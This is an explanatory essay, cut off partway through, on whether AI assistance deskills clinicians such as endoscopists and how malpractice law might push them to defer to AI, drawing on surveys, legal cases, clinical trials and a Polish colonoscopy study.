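# Deskilling from AI assistance and practitioners' declining ability to override it

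## Deskilling, overriding AI and the professional standard of care

Deskilling is the loss of a practitioner's skill because a tool now does the work that exercised it. The idea goes back to Harry Braverman's 1974 account of how employers broke skilled work into standard tasks that needed less expertise. Writers on medicine, law and software engineering now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Professionals who use AI every day may become worse at doing the same work without it, and may then struggle to recognise when it is wrong or to justify overruling it to a manager or a court.

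During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera along the patient's colon and looks for adenomas, growths that are not cancer but can become it. Some clinics use computer-aided detection (CADe), software that analyses the video in real time and marks suspected lesions on the screen. Suppose an endoscopist has worked with CADe for a year when a server fault takes it offline one morning. Halfway through an examination, she sees a flat patch, slightly paler than the tissue around it, that may or may not be an adenoma. Removing healthy tissue would expose the patient to a small risk of bleeding for no benefit, but an adenoma left in place may grow for years before anyone looks again. She would usually check whether CADe had marked the patch, but now she has to decide without it.

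Unaided performance is how well a practitioner does a task with no AI available. The usual measure for endoscopists is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Downtime is any period without the software, whether or not the hospital planned it.

If CADe is running and no box appears around the same patch, the endoscopist overrides the software by removing the patch anyway. An override is any decision against an AI system's output, including action where the system raised no alert. If she moves on because no box appeared, without asking herself whether the software was right, she defers to it. Deference means adopting an output without independently judging that it is right. If she studies the patch, concludes that it is harmless and moves on, she has not deferred. An onlooker would see her do the same thing in both cases,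 so deference is hard to detect from records of what clinicians did.

Pressures unrelated to skill can also discourage practitioners from overriding AI. Black Book Research polled 202 nurses in August 2026. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. The poll is small, but it suggests that a nurse may know the system is wrong and still find it easier to comply.

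### Four different problems

*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the medical literature, discusses deskilling alongside upskilling inhibition, in which reliance on AI takes away the chance to develop new or advanced skills, especially for trainees. A closely related and more common term is never-skilling, which means that a trainee fails to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Practice may restore an endoscopist's lost eye for flat adenomas, but a trainee who never developed that skill has nothing to restore and no earlier record that would reveal the gap. Good results can hide the problem for a long time. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University who studies software developers, describes such people as "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

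Mis-skilling means learning a tool's errors as if they were knowledge. If a CADe system regularly misses one kind of flat lesion, a trainee who learns to examine the colon with it may come to regard such lesions as normal tissue, and she will keep doing so when the software is off. Her average performance might look respectable, since her mistakes would be concentrated in the cases where the software also fails.

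Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its failure to flag a problem, despite evidence against it while the machine is in use. Unlike deskilling, it can affect a fully skilled endoscopist, who may see a lesion but leave it because computer-aided detection (CADe) hasn't marked it, even though she would have removed it with CADe off. Researchers measure automation bias by having the tool give wrong output while practitioners use it. Measuring deskilling requires taking the tool away and comparing practitioners with their earlier selves or with colleagues who never used it.

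Much of the literature conflates loss of skill with distorted judgement. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, a philosophical article on precision medicine, groups existing accounts of physician deskilling. In one group, skills fade because clinicians hand over the task. In another, the tool distorts judgement, as when a doctor revises a correct first impression after a misleading suggestion from the software. Germenis uses "deskilling" for both. With this wider usage, an experiment on misleading advice can be mistaken for evidence that doctors have lost a skill, even though it did not test for skill loss.

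Researchers have not settled whether over-reliance on AI causes deskilling or results from it. Natali and colleagues found papers that take each view, and both could be true of the same person at different times.

### Why unused skills decay

The simplest reason for deskilling is lack of practice. Germenis, drawing on earlier reviews, writes that when clinicians use a perceptual or procedural skill less often by themselves, they lose opportunities to repeat, correct and consolidate it, and the skill becomes less robust.

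A clinician who relies on AI can handle as many cases as before and still lose the feedback that corrects her own judgement. An endoscopist who judges a patch for herself, removes it and reads the pathologist's report a few days later finds out whether she was right. If she waits for the software to mark the patch before forming a view, she learns from the report only whether the software was right.

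Attention also shifts when people hand a mental task to something outside their heads, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. Clinicians who do this tend to go from doing the task to monitoring a system that does it, which takes a different skill. Experienced endoscopists in Poland found fewer adenomas without AI after its introduction than they had before. Lenharo also reported the researchers' suggestion that continuous exposure to AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide unaided. If reduced effort rather than lost ability explains the decline, the skill may still be there and be much easier to recover than one that has decayed.

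These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them was thin until recently. The systematic part of the review by Natali and colleagues covered 22 papers, all of them interview studies, reviews, essays or opinion pieces. None was an experiment that measured clinicians' skill before and after they began using AI. Natali and colleagues also acknowledge that AI does not erode skill everywhere. Some systems can work as tutors, and some physicians may replace old skills with new ones in checking and integrating AI output.

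### Negligence and the standard of care

Suppose the endoscopist left the patch alone, it was an adenoma, and the patient developed cancer there and sued. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a patient suing for negligence must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the patient suffered actual harm. Duty is seldom in doubt. Causation can be difficult to prove, since the patient has to show that removing the patch would probably have prevented the cancer. But much of the argument is usually about breach.

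A professional breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires. In an ordinary accident case, a court asks what a reasonable person would have done. In medicine, many courts have instead looked to custom, meaning what competent doctors ordinarily do, because they considered judges and juries poorly placed to second-guess clinical choices. Courts in some American states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done and treat custom as strong evidence of the answer. Under either approach, a change in what most doctors do can change what the law expects of each of them. Some legal scholars therefore describe a loop in which using AI weakens skill, weak skill makes overriding the AI hard to defend, and deferring to it becomes custom.

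Courts learn what the custom is from expert witnesses. Each side typically calls a practitioner in the same field to testify about what a competent colleague would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, a malpractice claim usually fails without such testimony unless a layperson can recognise the error, as when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside the patient.

The English rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy that his doctor had given without a muscle relaxant. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in the field accepts as proper, even if others would have acted differently. The endoscopist therefore has to show only that a responsible group of her colleagues, not necessarily most of them, would have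 left the patch.

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited that protection. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a judge may reject expert opinion in the doctor's favour if it lacks a logical basis. The court expected judges to do so only rarely.

American law has a blunter version of the same idea in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a shipping case. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive weather warnings, and most tug owners did not supply one. Even so, Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. Courts have seldom applied this reasoning to doctors. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Supreme Court of Washington held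 ophthalmologists liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people her age. A court could in theory also apply the principle to a profession that had come to rely on a device too readily.

### How many professionals use AI, and how many worry

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 72% of physicians said they used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The more widely seen figure of 81% also includes those who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, so the endoscopist's situation is still far from typical.

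Doctors' use of AI is growing quickly. Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that 74% of US doctors use generative AI at work at least weekly, up from 38% a year earlier. By November, more than half of the physicians in a survey by the medical network Doximity used AI daily, according to *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026). Usage records, which do not rely on memory, also show rapid growth. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. Its monthly active users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, where they have less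 skill to lose but are also less likely to notice a wrong answer.

Adoption is lower elsewhere. An Elsevier survey of 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries, run from December 2025 to February 2026, found that 57% of physicians and 41% of nurses used AI for work, according to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*.

Lawyers have adopted AI at a similar speed. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reported that the share of attorneys using AI rose from 30% to 62% in two years. The share was 83% among more than 700 lawyers in Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), and 94% among 543 British legal professionals in LexisNexis' *Scaling up*. The 94% figure may be too high, because LexisNexis sells legal AI and people who answer a survey about AI may be keener on it than their colleagues.

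Figures for worry vary much more, largely because the questions do. The most prominent come from Lenharo's article in *Nature*, which reported that 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses "worried about losing their skills". These figures match the Wolters Kluwer report, for which the polling firm Ipsos questioned 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels in March 2026. With samples of that size, the gap between doctors and nurses could easily be chance. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a clinical reference product that competes with general-purpose chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in clinicians' doubts about AI. More importantly, Ipsos asked how concerned respondents were about deskilling from over-reliance on AI, which is not quite the same as asking whether they feared for their own skills.

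The American Medical Association found that 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. It asked separately about physicians' own skills and those of current medical students and residents. About 70% were somewhat or very concerned about the students and residents, but only 28% about themselves. Among physicians with less than ten years in practice, 35% were concerned about their own skills. Diagnostic Imaging summarised another survey, in which 39% of clinicians were concerned about over-reliance and a resulting loss of clinical skills.

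Lawyers, too, worry most about their juniors. In LexisNexis' *The mentorship gap*, a January 2026 survey of 873 legal professionals in the United Kingdom, 72% feared that junior lawyers who use AI would struggle to develop legal reasoning and argumentation. Bloomberg Law concluded from its own survey that AI was not eroding skills. But a survey of lawyers can only collect their impressions, and a lawyer who always has AI on has few chances to discover what she can no longer do without it. The same limitation applies to the figure of 28% for physicians who worry about their own skills. Trainees may be at greater risk than established doctors, or established doctors may be poor judges of their own decline.

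## The case that AI use and legal deference reinforce each other

The legal side of this argument goes back to *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, in which Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) considered what effect American malpractice law would have once a machine could diagnose some condition better than doctors. They predicted that fear of liability would first push hospitals to use the machine and then make doctors reluctant to disagree with it. Human expertise in that field would shrink, leaving fewer people able to notice when the machine was wrong.

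### From better diagnosis to lost expertise

Froomkin and colleagues start from two assumptions. The first is that AI will at some point diagnose more accurately than doctors in at least one specialty, by a statistically significant margin. They also assume that the AI makes fewer errors of one kind, such as missed tumours, without making more of the other, such as false alarms. The second is that a treating doctor remains with the patient. The AI either replaces a specialist who works elsewhere, such as a radiologist reading scans, or takes over only part of the treating doctor's diagnostic work, as CADe does for the endoscopist.

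If the first assumption holds, a hospital that does not use the AI exposes its patients to avoidable errors. In states where courts ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, Froomkin and colleagues expect strong legal pressure to adopt the AI as soon as the evidence is clear, unless the cost is very high. In states that still accept custom as a defence, the pressure would come later, once most specialists used it.

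They point out that the standard of care has changed quickly before. Courts began to require x-rays for suspected fractures soon after the technology appeared. Automated external defibrillators became standard for first responders in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. AI could spread faster than either, because a hospital can send a scan to software running elsewhere instead of buying and housing a new machine.

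Courts can also hold on to a technology for too long. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heart would halve both deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that prediction, but juries kept finding against doctors, and hospitals still use the monitors in about 85% of American births. If AI followed the same course, doctors might feel bound to use it even after the evidence for it had weakened.

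Froomkin and colleagues accept that a doctor and an AI may do better together than either does alone, since they tend to make different mistakes. They think the combination would then become the standard of care, but they expect that to last only until the AI alone does as well as the pair.

Hospitals might cut back on specialists well before then. At first, they would pay for both the AI and the same number of doctors to check it. To save money, they would later have fewer doctors review more cases each, until the doctors had time to catch only the obvious mistakes. The doctors would probably still be liable for the ones they missed. Medical students would avoid a specialty with few jobs, and only a handful of specialists and researchers would still have the expertise.

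This is mainly a prediction about a shrinking profession. Froomkin and colleagues write that it is "too early to say" whether AI erodes the diagnostic skill of doctors who stay in practice. They also mention that software which ranks the likely diagnoses could instead sharpen a doctor's judgement.

Froomkin and colleagues describe a closed loop in the data from which AI learns. A diagnostic system usually learns from cases that human experts have labelled. When a sharper scanner comes into use, someone has to label a new set of images, and by then few people may be able to do it. The problem gets worse if AI also chooses the treatment. A system that always recommends the same drug for a certain cancer will never produce evidence that radiation would have worked better. Froomkin and colleagues argue that doctors could no longer be confident that such a system was still good or improving, not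 that it must deteriorate.

They write that a doctor who overrides a more accurate AI takes "a terrible malpractice risk". If she rejects the AI's plausible diagnosis and the patient comes to harm, the patient's lawyer can point to the AI's better record. If she follows a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and relying on the AI has become the standard of care, negligence will be much harder to prove. Since she doesn't know the outcome in advance, deferring is legally safer, even when she has good reason to think she is right.

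This protection has limits. Froomkin and colleagues say that a doctor who followed a ludicrous diagnosis could still be negligent, and that one who believes the AI has made a mistake has a duty to step in. They also concede that malpractice law may not be the decisive cause, because economic pressure could produce much the same result without it if AI is cheap enough.

### The six links

The loop from AI use to deference and back again is wider than the one Froomkin and colleagues describe. It combines their legal reasoning with other writers' arguments about skill, and it has six links:

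1. Practitioners use AI routinely and so do less of the work unaided.
2. Their unaided performance falls.
3. They recognise fewer of the AI's errors and can give fewer reasons against its output.
4. Overriding the AI becomes hard to defend.
5. Practitioners defer more often.
6. Deference becomes custom, and expert witnesses who also defer confirm it.

Links 1, 2, 3 and 5 are empirical, so researchers can test them by observing what practitioners do with and without AI. Link 4 is mainly legal because it depends on what a court would accept as a good reason for an override, though doctors may also defer because they fear a lawsuit they would win. Link 6 is partly empirical and partly legal. A survey could establish what most practitioners do, but the law where they work determines whether that practice sets the standard of care.

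The reasoning behind the first three links is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed how automating an industrial process can add to the human operator's problems. Designers typically gave the routine work to the machine and left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator therefore faced only the hard cases and no longer got the practice that would have prepared her for them.

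The endoscopist could end up in the same position. If CADe marks nearly every ordinary adenoma, her judgement matters most for the flat, pale patches that the software tends to miss. But she now spends less time searching for adenomas by herself, which is how she learned to see the difficult ones. As the software improves, the cases where she needs to correct it become rarer and probably harder.

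Natali and colleagues argue that doctors who work with AI may lose confidence as well as skill, and so come to depend on it even where human expertise remains essential. This could strengthen link 5 directly, since an endoscopist who no longer trusts her judgment may leave a patch alone even if her judgment is still good. Natali and colleagues borrow the psychologist Gary Klein's term "second singularity" for the point where repeated delegation has caused an irreversible loss of know-how.

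Less experienced clinicians may be the most vulnerable. In *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine*, Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2026) warn that they may accept AI's decisions without question. The risk may grow, they add, as more of the workforce consists of people who never did the work before automation. A department could therefore lose skill even if none of its doctors did, if those who trained without AI retired and were replaced by colleagues who never learned the skills. Monteith and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may go on reproducing an AI's biased recommendations after they stop using it. Their article reviews earlier work and presents no new data. It also does not cover malpractice, so it does not support the legal links.

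The step from link 3 to link 4 depends on the endoscopist's ability to explain her decision. To defend removing a patch that the software did not flag, she has to say what she saw and why it outweighed the software's result. A skilled endoscopist might describe the patch's edge, colour and surface pattern, but one whose skill has faded might be able to say only that it looked odd. That is unlikely to persuade a court that has just heard how accurate the software is.

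Under English law, doctors already need to give explanations of this kind. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, writes that judges increasingly rely on clinical guidelines as evidence of reasonable practice. A doctor who departs from an established protocol without explaining why may therefore be found negligent. If a hospital's protocol required doctors to follow CADe, they would presumably need to explain an override too. Berz rejects the view that a doctor is automatically negligent for failing to defer to a more accurate machine, but she warns that if the law leaves accountability unclear, effective control over decisions may pass from clinicians to opaque technical systems.

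Some writers believe the change in link 6 has begun. Aiersilan (2026) argues in the preprint *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* that the design of clinical AI already works as a form of medical regulation and is reshaping the standard of care. The argument draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who held that software design can govern behaviour much as law does. If that is right, a default setting in hospital software could change what most doctors do before any court or professional body considers the matter.

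Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, is more cautious. She told Medical Economics (2025) that jurors may begin to see AI use as the reasonable choice, even where it departs from the traditional standard of care. Physicians Practice (May 2026) reported her view that the standard may already be moving faster than most physicians realise. But she says the safest course for now is to use AI to confirm a clinical judgement and not to replace it.

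Gerke's remarks mostly concern the use of AI, whereas link 6 requires a custom of deferring to it. An endoscopist could follow a custom of using CADe by looking at every box it drew, even if she rejected half of them. Froomkin and colleagues connect use to deference by assuming that the AI becomes so accurate that a doctor's disagreement usually makes the result worse. Under that assumption, the reasons for consulting the AI are also reasons for following it. If the AI were less accurate, a legal duty to use it would not by itself give doctors a reason to defer to it.

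### What would make it a loop

The six links form a self-reinforcing loop only if link 6 also strengthens link 1. It would do so through liability. Once deference is the custom, a doctor gains little legal protection by forming her own view first, and she takes a risk whenever that view differs from the AI's. This gives her less reason to work unaided, so she gets less practice and her skill is already lower when the cycle repeats.

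A steady rise in deference would not show a feedback loop. Doctors might defer more each year because the AI kept improving, while their skills faded without affecting the outcome. Better evidence would be deference that kept rising while the AI's accuracy stayed the same, especially if it rose most among the practitioners who had lost the most skill.

A feedback loop can also increase deference without making it universal. Suppose that doctors start to defer in 10 more cases out of every hundred. The resulting loss of skill and growth in legal caution lead them to defer in another 5, then another 2.5, with each increase half the size of the one before. The total rise levels off near 20 cases per hundred, twice the original increase, and doctors still override the AI in some cases. Deference would become nearly universal only if the increases shrank much more slowly or not at all.

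The links may also operate at different speeds. Skill might fade within months, while a malpractice case can take years to reach judgment, so the legal links would lag far behind the rest if doctors changed their behaviour only after a court ruled. But Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals and insurers to require the use of AI as soon as going without it looks risky. A similar rule against overriding AI could change what doctors do before anyone had sued over an override.

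Froomkin and colleagues considered two ways of making overrides easier to defend. The first would make a doctor liable for overriding an AI only if she was grossly negligent, but keep her liable for failing to override it when she should have. They worried that doctors would then override too freely, and some patients would lose the benefit of a correct diagnosis. They preferred the second, which would define the standard of care as AI together with meaningful review by a doctor. A patient could not then argue that failing to defer to the AI was negligent in itself, but the doctor would still have to show that her decision was appropriate on the facts.

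They admit that this would be expensive, because hospitals would have to pay for the AI and keep the doctors, and that some patients might be unable to afford the resulting care. They would also leave courts to decide, case by case, what counts as meaningful review.

Their solution depends on the reviewing doctor's ability to tell when the AI is wrong. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, writes that a growing body of research shows that physicians and other providers are poorly prepared for the burden of making medical AI safe and effective. If the first three links hold, years of working with AI would leave them even less prepared, and a rule requiring their review would protect patients less than it appeared to.

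## The case that the loss is unproven, acceptable or not driven by law

Critics raise three independent objections to the loop. Some doubt that AI has weakened unaided performance on any large scale. Others accept that it may have, but think patients gain more than they lose, as they did when medicine gave up older skills. Still others argue that the law isn't driving the loss, because courts still give great weight to custom and most doctors still diagnose without AI.

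### Thin evidence and earlier tools

The Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* reports little empirical evidence so far that AI will cause widespread deskilling. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched four medical research databases and found only one study that directly measured physicians' unaided performance after they had used AI. That was the Polish colonoscopy study, which had a before-and-after design, so factors other than AI could explain its result. Sánchez was the only person selecting studies and excluded preprints, so the review may have missed others.

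Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, compare this evidence with the record of earlier technologies. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Another, of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, found a lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used technology. Plato worried that writing would weaken the mind, and few people now think it did. On this view, anyone who claims that AI erodes skill has to explain why AI would differ from these tools.

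The precedents are weaker than they look. A pupil with a calculator usually has a teacher who sets and marks exercises, but nobody does that for a mid-career endoscopist. Older adults with sharper minds may simply be more likely to take up technology. Margondai and colleagues also cite a less reassuring case, in which the spatial memory of habitual satellite navigation users declined more steeply over three years.

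They conclude that the question is open, but suggest why generative AI might break the pattern. Earlier tools stored information or did calculations, while people still had to compose their own thoughts. A chatbot can also do the composing. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher quoted by Lenharo, makes a similar point. The argument applies more to a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis than to an endoscopist using CADe, which only helps with detection.

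Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when a machine performs a medical task entirely on its own. Until then, they write, clinicians have to review each suggestion and accept or override it, which exercises their judgement. They cite a study in which radiology residents who used AI to score lung disease made fewer errors and agreed with one another more often. But the residents were using the tool, so the result doesn't show what they could do without it. Bainbridge's industrial operators are also evidence against the argument, because they lost practice under only partial automation. Oettl and colleagues consider never-skilling a greater long-term threat than deskilling.

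The shortage of evidence for skill loss is also little reassurance. Sánchez points out that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom make them large enough to detect harms. If few people have looked for skill loss, the literature would contain few examples of it even if it were common.

### Skills that medicine can afford to lose

Robert Wachter, who chairs the medicine department at the University of California, San Francisco, takes the possibility of deskilling seriously but doesn't think it is always a problem. "I think the big question is going to be: So what?" he said in Rosenbluth's 2025 New York Times article, *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* Many doctors would struggle to examine a heart or lungs the way doctors did in the 1700s, without a stethoscope, and patients are no worse off. Wachter told AAMC that he can no longer read a map, "and that's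 fine".

Wachter also thinks that refusing AI because it might erode skills means accepting the harms of the status quo, which he calls "immoral". Health care already gives many patients poor treatment, burns out its staff and costs more than people can afford.

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in the United States, describes a more recent precedent in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, a Newsweek article from November (Tanner, 2026). He once worried that younger colleagues trained in robotic surgery and in laparoscopic surgery, which uses a camera and small incisions, would not know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

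In Chehade's example, the loss became tolerable because the newer techniques improved enough to treat the complications they caused. That took years, and in the meantime some patients still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way. For colonoscopy, the equivalent would be software that also reliably finds the flat, pale patches and is almost always available. Chehade says that doctors have to work towards such solutions.

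Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital London who wrote an editorial alongside the Polish study, thinks AI differs from older tools because it needs continuing human supervision. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, and its performance can change when conditions do. He told Rosenbluth that even a change in overhead lighting can make the results go badly wrong. Doctors are supposed to protect patients when that happens, but he asked, "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?"

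Ahmad's answer is persuasive for errors that a skilled doctor can see in a single patient, but other failures can't be seen that way. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Clinicians had not recognised how poor it was, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. Hospitals therefore need statistical audits however skilled their doctors are. But an audit comes too late to help the patient being treated, and someone with clinical expertise still has to establish what the right answers were.

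Wachter's and Ahmad's views are closer than they first appear. Wachter accepts that deskilling could harm patients while only some hospitals have AI, because a doctor who depends on it might move to a hospital without it. He wants physicians to keep their skills and suggests AI tools that periodically test or coach them. Some health systems have invested in simulators that could let doctors practise without AI. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, says "we're screwed" if the tools remain imperfect and doctors can't work without them, according to Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025).

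### What doctors achieve with AI

The best evidence for accepting some loss of skill comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software sorted mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, while the reading workload fell by 44%.

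Extra detections would be less impressive if more cancers had also been missed. Researchers check for this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had decided beforehand to call AI non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the top of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just within that limit. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes a modest increase.

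In the trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused harm. But most of the extra cancers found with AI were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, describes this as a sign of real benefit.

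MASAI tested screening programmes and did not measure how well the radiologists read mammograms alone afterwards. The 44% fall in workload is a large saving for a hospital, but it could also mean less practice for each radiologist.

In endoscopy, a rough calculation suggests that the gain from CADe can outweigh the loss of unaided skill. In a randomised trial of 685 patients described by Sánchez, CADe raised the ADR from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of about 14 percentage points. The Polish endoscopists' unaided rate fell by six points. If both figures held at a clinic that used CADe for 90 of every 100 colonoscopies, its endoscopists would find adenomas in about 13 more patients among the 90 and in about one fewer among the other 10. The clinic would find adenomas in more patients overall unless CADe was off for more than about 70 of every 100 colonoscopies.

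This calculation favours AI. It combines results from different doctors. Margondai and colleagues cite another randomised trial in which similar software did not improve detection. The calculation also assumes that the gain from CADe stays the same as skill fades. AAMC describes a Danish study in which experienced endoscopists' detection rate rose by more than 12% with AI, while inexperienced ones did not improve significantly. If endoscopists need skill to benefit from CADe, losing it would reduce their performance with the software as well as without it.

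Trials of language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have given less consistent results. Sánchez describes one in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a different trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026) reported both effects from a randomised evaluation in uro-oncology, the treatment of urological cancers.

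*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these trials, involved real patients and 103 clinical officers in Kenya. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often provide primary care where physicians are scarce. About half of those in the trial had a language model in their electronic records that checked their entries and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Among the 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect. The officers with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

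The officers often rejected at least some of the AI's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, but the officers followed it fully in only 195. The panel thought the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 521 of those, the officer had rejected some or all of the advice. In these clinics, ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. But patients joined the trial over only three months, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that longer reliance could erode skills.

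AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests this is because its output is easier to check. A radiologist can check an area the AI has marked by looking at it, but a doctor checking a chatbot's diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning she would have done without it. No trial has tested this explanation. If it is right, unaided skill matters most in work such as open-ended diagnosis, where the evidence that AI helps is weakest.

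### Custom still protects unaided practice

The legal reply starts with current custom. Sánchez writes that using medical AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. Few of the physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association used AI to help with diagnosis. An endoscopist who examines a patch, relies on her own judgement and records her reasons is therefore doing what competent colleagues do, even if software disagrees with her.

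In England, the *Bolam* rule could protect an endoscopist who overrides computer-aided detection (CADe) from a finding of negligence, even after most endoscopists have come to defer to it, as long as a responsible group of them still use their own judgment.

Fear of being sued can also discourage doctors from deferring to AI. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, asked Wachter whether it was fair to leave the physician "holding the bag" when an AI that has been right 20 times in a row gets something wrong. A doctor who expects to be blamed has a reason to check the AI's answer, although she may also be sued for rejecting a correct one.

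Deference to AI could spread for reasons that have little to do with malpractice law, such as cost-cutting or the extra paperwork an override can create. In that case, adding staff or reducing paperwork would help more than a legal reform that protected overrides.

This reply is strongest as a description of the present. Custom protects unaided practice because it is common now, and the loop is a prediction that it will become rare.

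### The points in dispute

| Question | The case for the loop | The replies |
|---|---|---|
| Does unaided skill fall? | Practitioners who hand over a task get less practice at it. | Field evidence is thin, and calculators improved pupils' skills (Margondai and colleagues). |
| Does it return? | Repeated delegation may make the loss irreversible. | Simulators and regular testing may preserve or restore it. |
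| Does its loss impair overriding? | Doctors without the skill cannot spot the AI's errors (Ahmad). | Better tools may leave fewer errors to spot, and audits can find some that individual doctors miss. |
| Does liability favour deference? | Overriding a more accurate AI is a serious malpractice risk (Froomkin and colleagues). | A doctor who trusts a mistaken AI may be the one who gets sued (Mello). |
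| Does custom drift? | Using AI becomes standard practice, and then deferring to it does. | Most doctors still diagnose without AI, and using it does not require deferring to it. |
| How often is the unaided skill still needed? | Doctors need it whenever the AI is wrong or unavailable. | They may need it rarely enough for the gains to outweigh the loss. |

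## Whether endoscopists detect less without AI after using it

Researchers have tested the second step in the loop, a fall in unaided performance, most directly in colonoscopy. Endoscopists repeat the same examination many times a week, pathologists check what they remove, and clinics can switch CADe off, so researchers can fairly easily count what endoscopists find without it. A study in Poland found that unaided detection fell markedly after endoscopists began using CADe. Studies in Japan and Norway found no such fall, and the Polish result could have several explanations other than lost skill.

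### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced CADe between 25 November and 14 December 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before CADe arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after CADe arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

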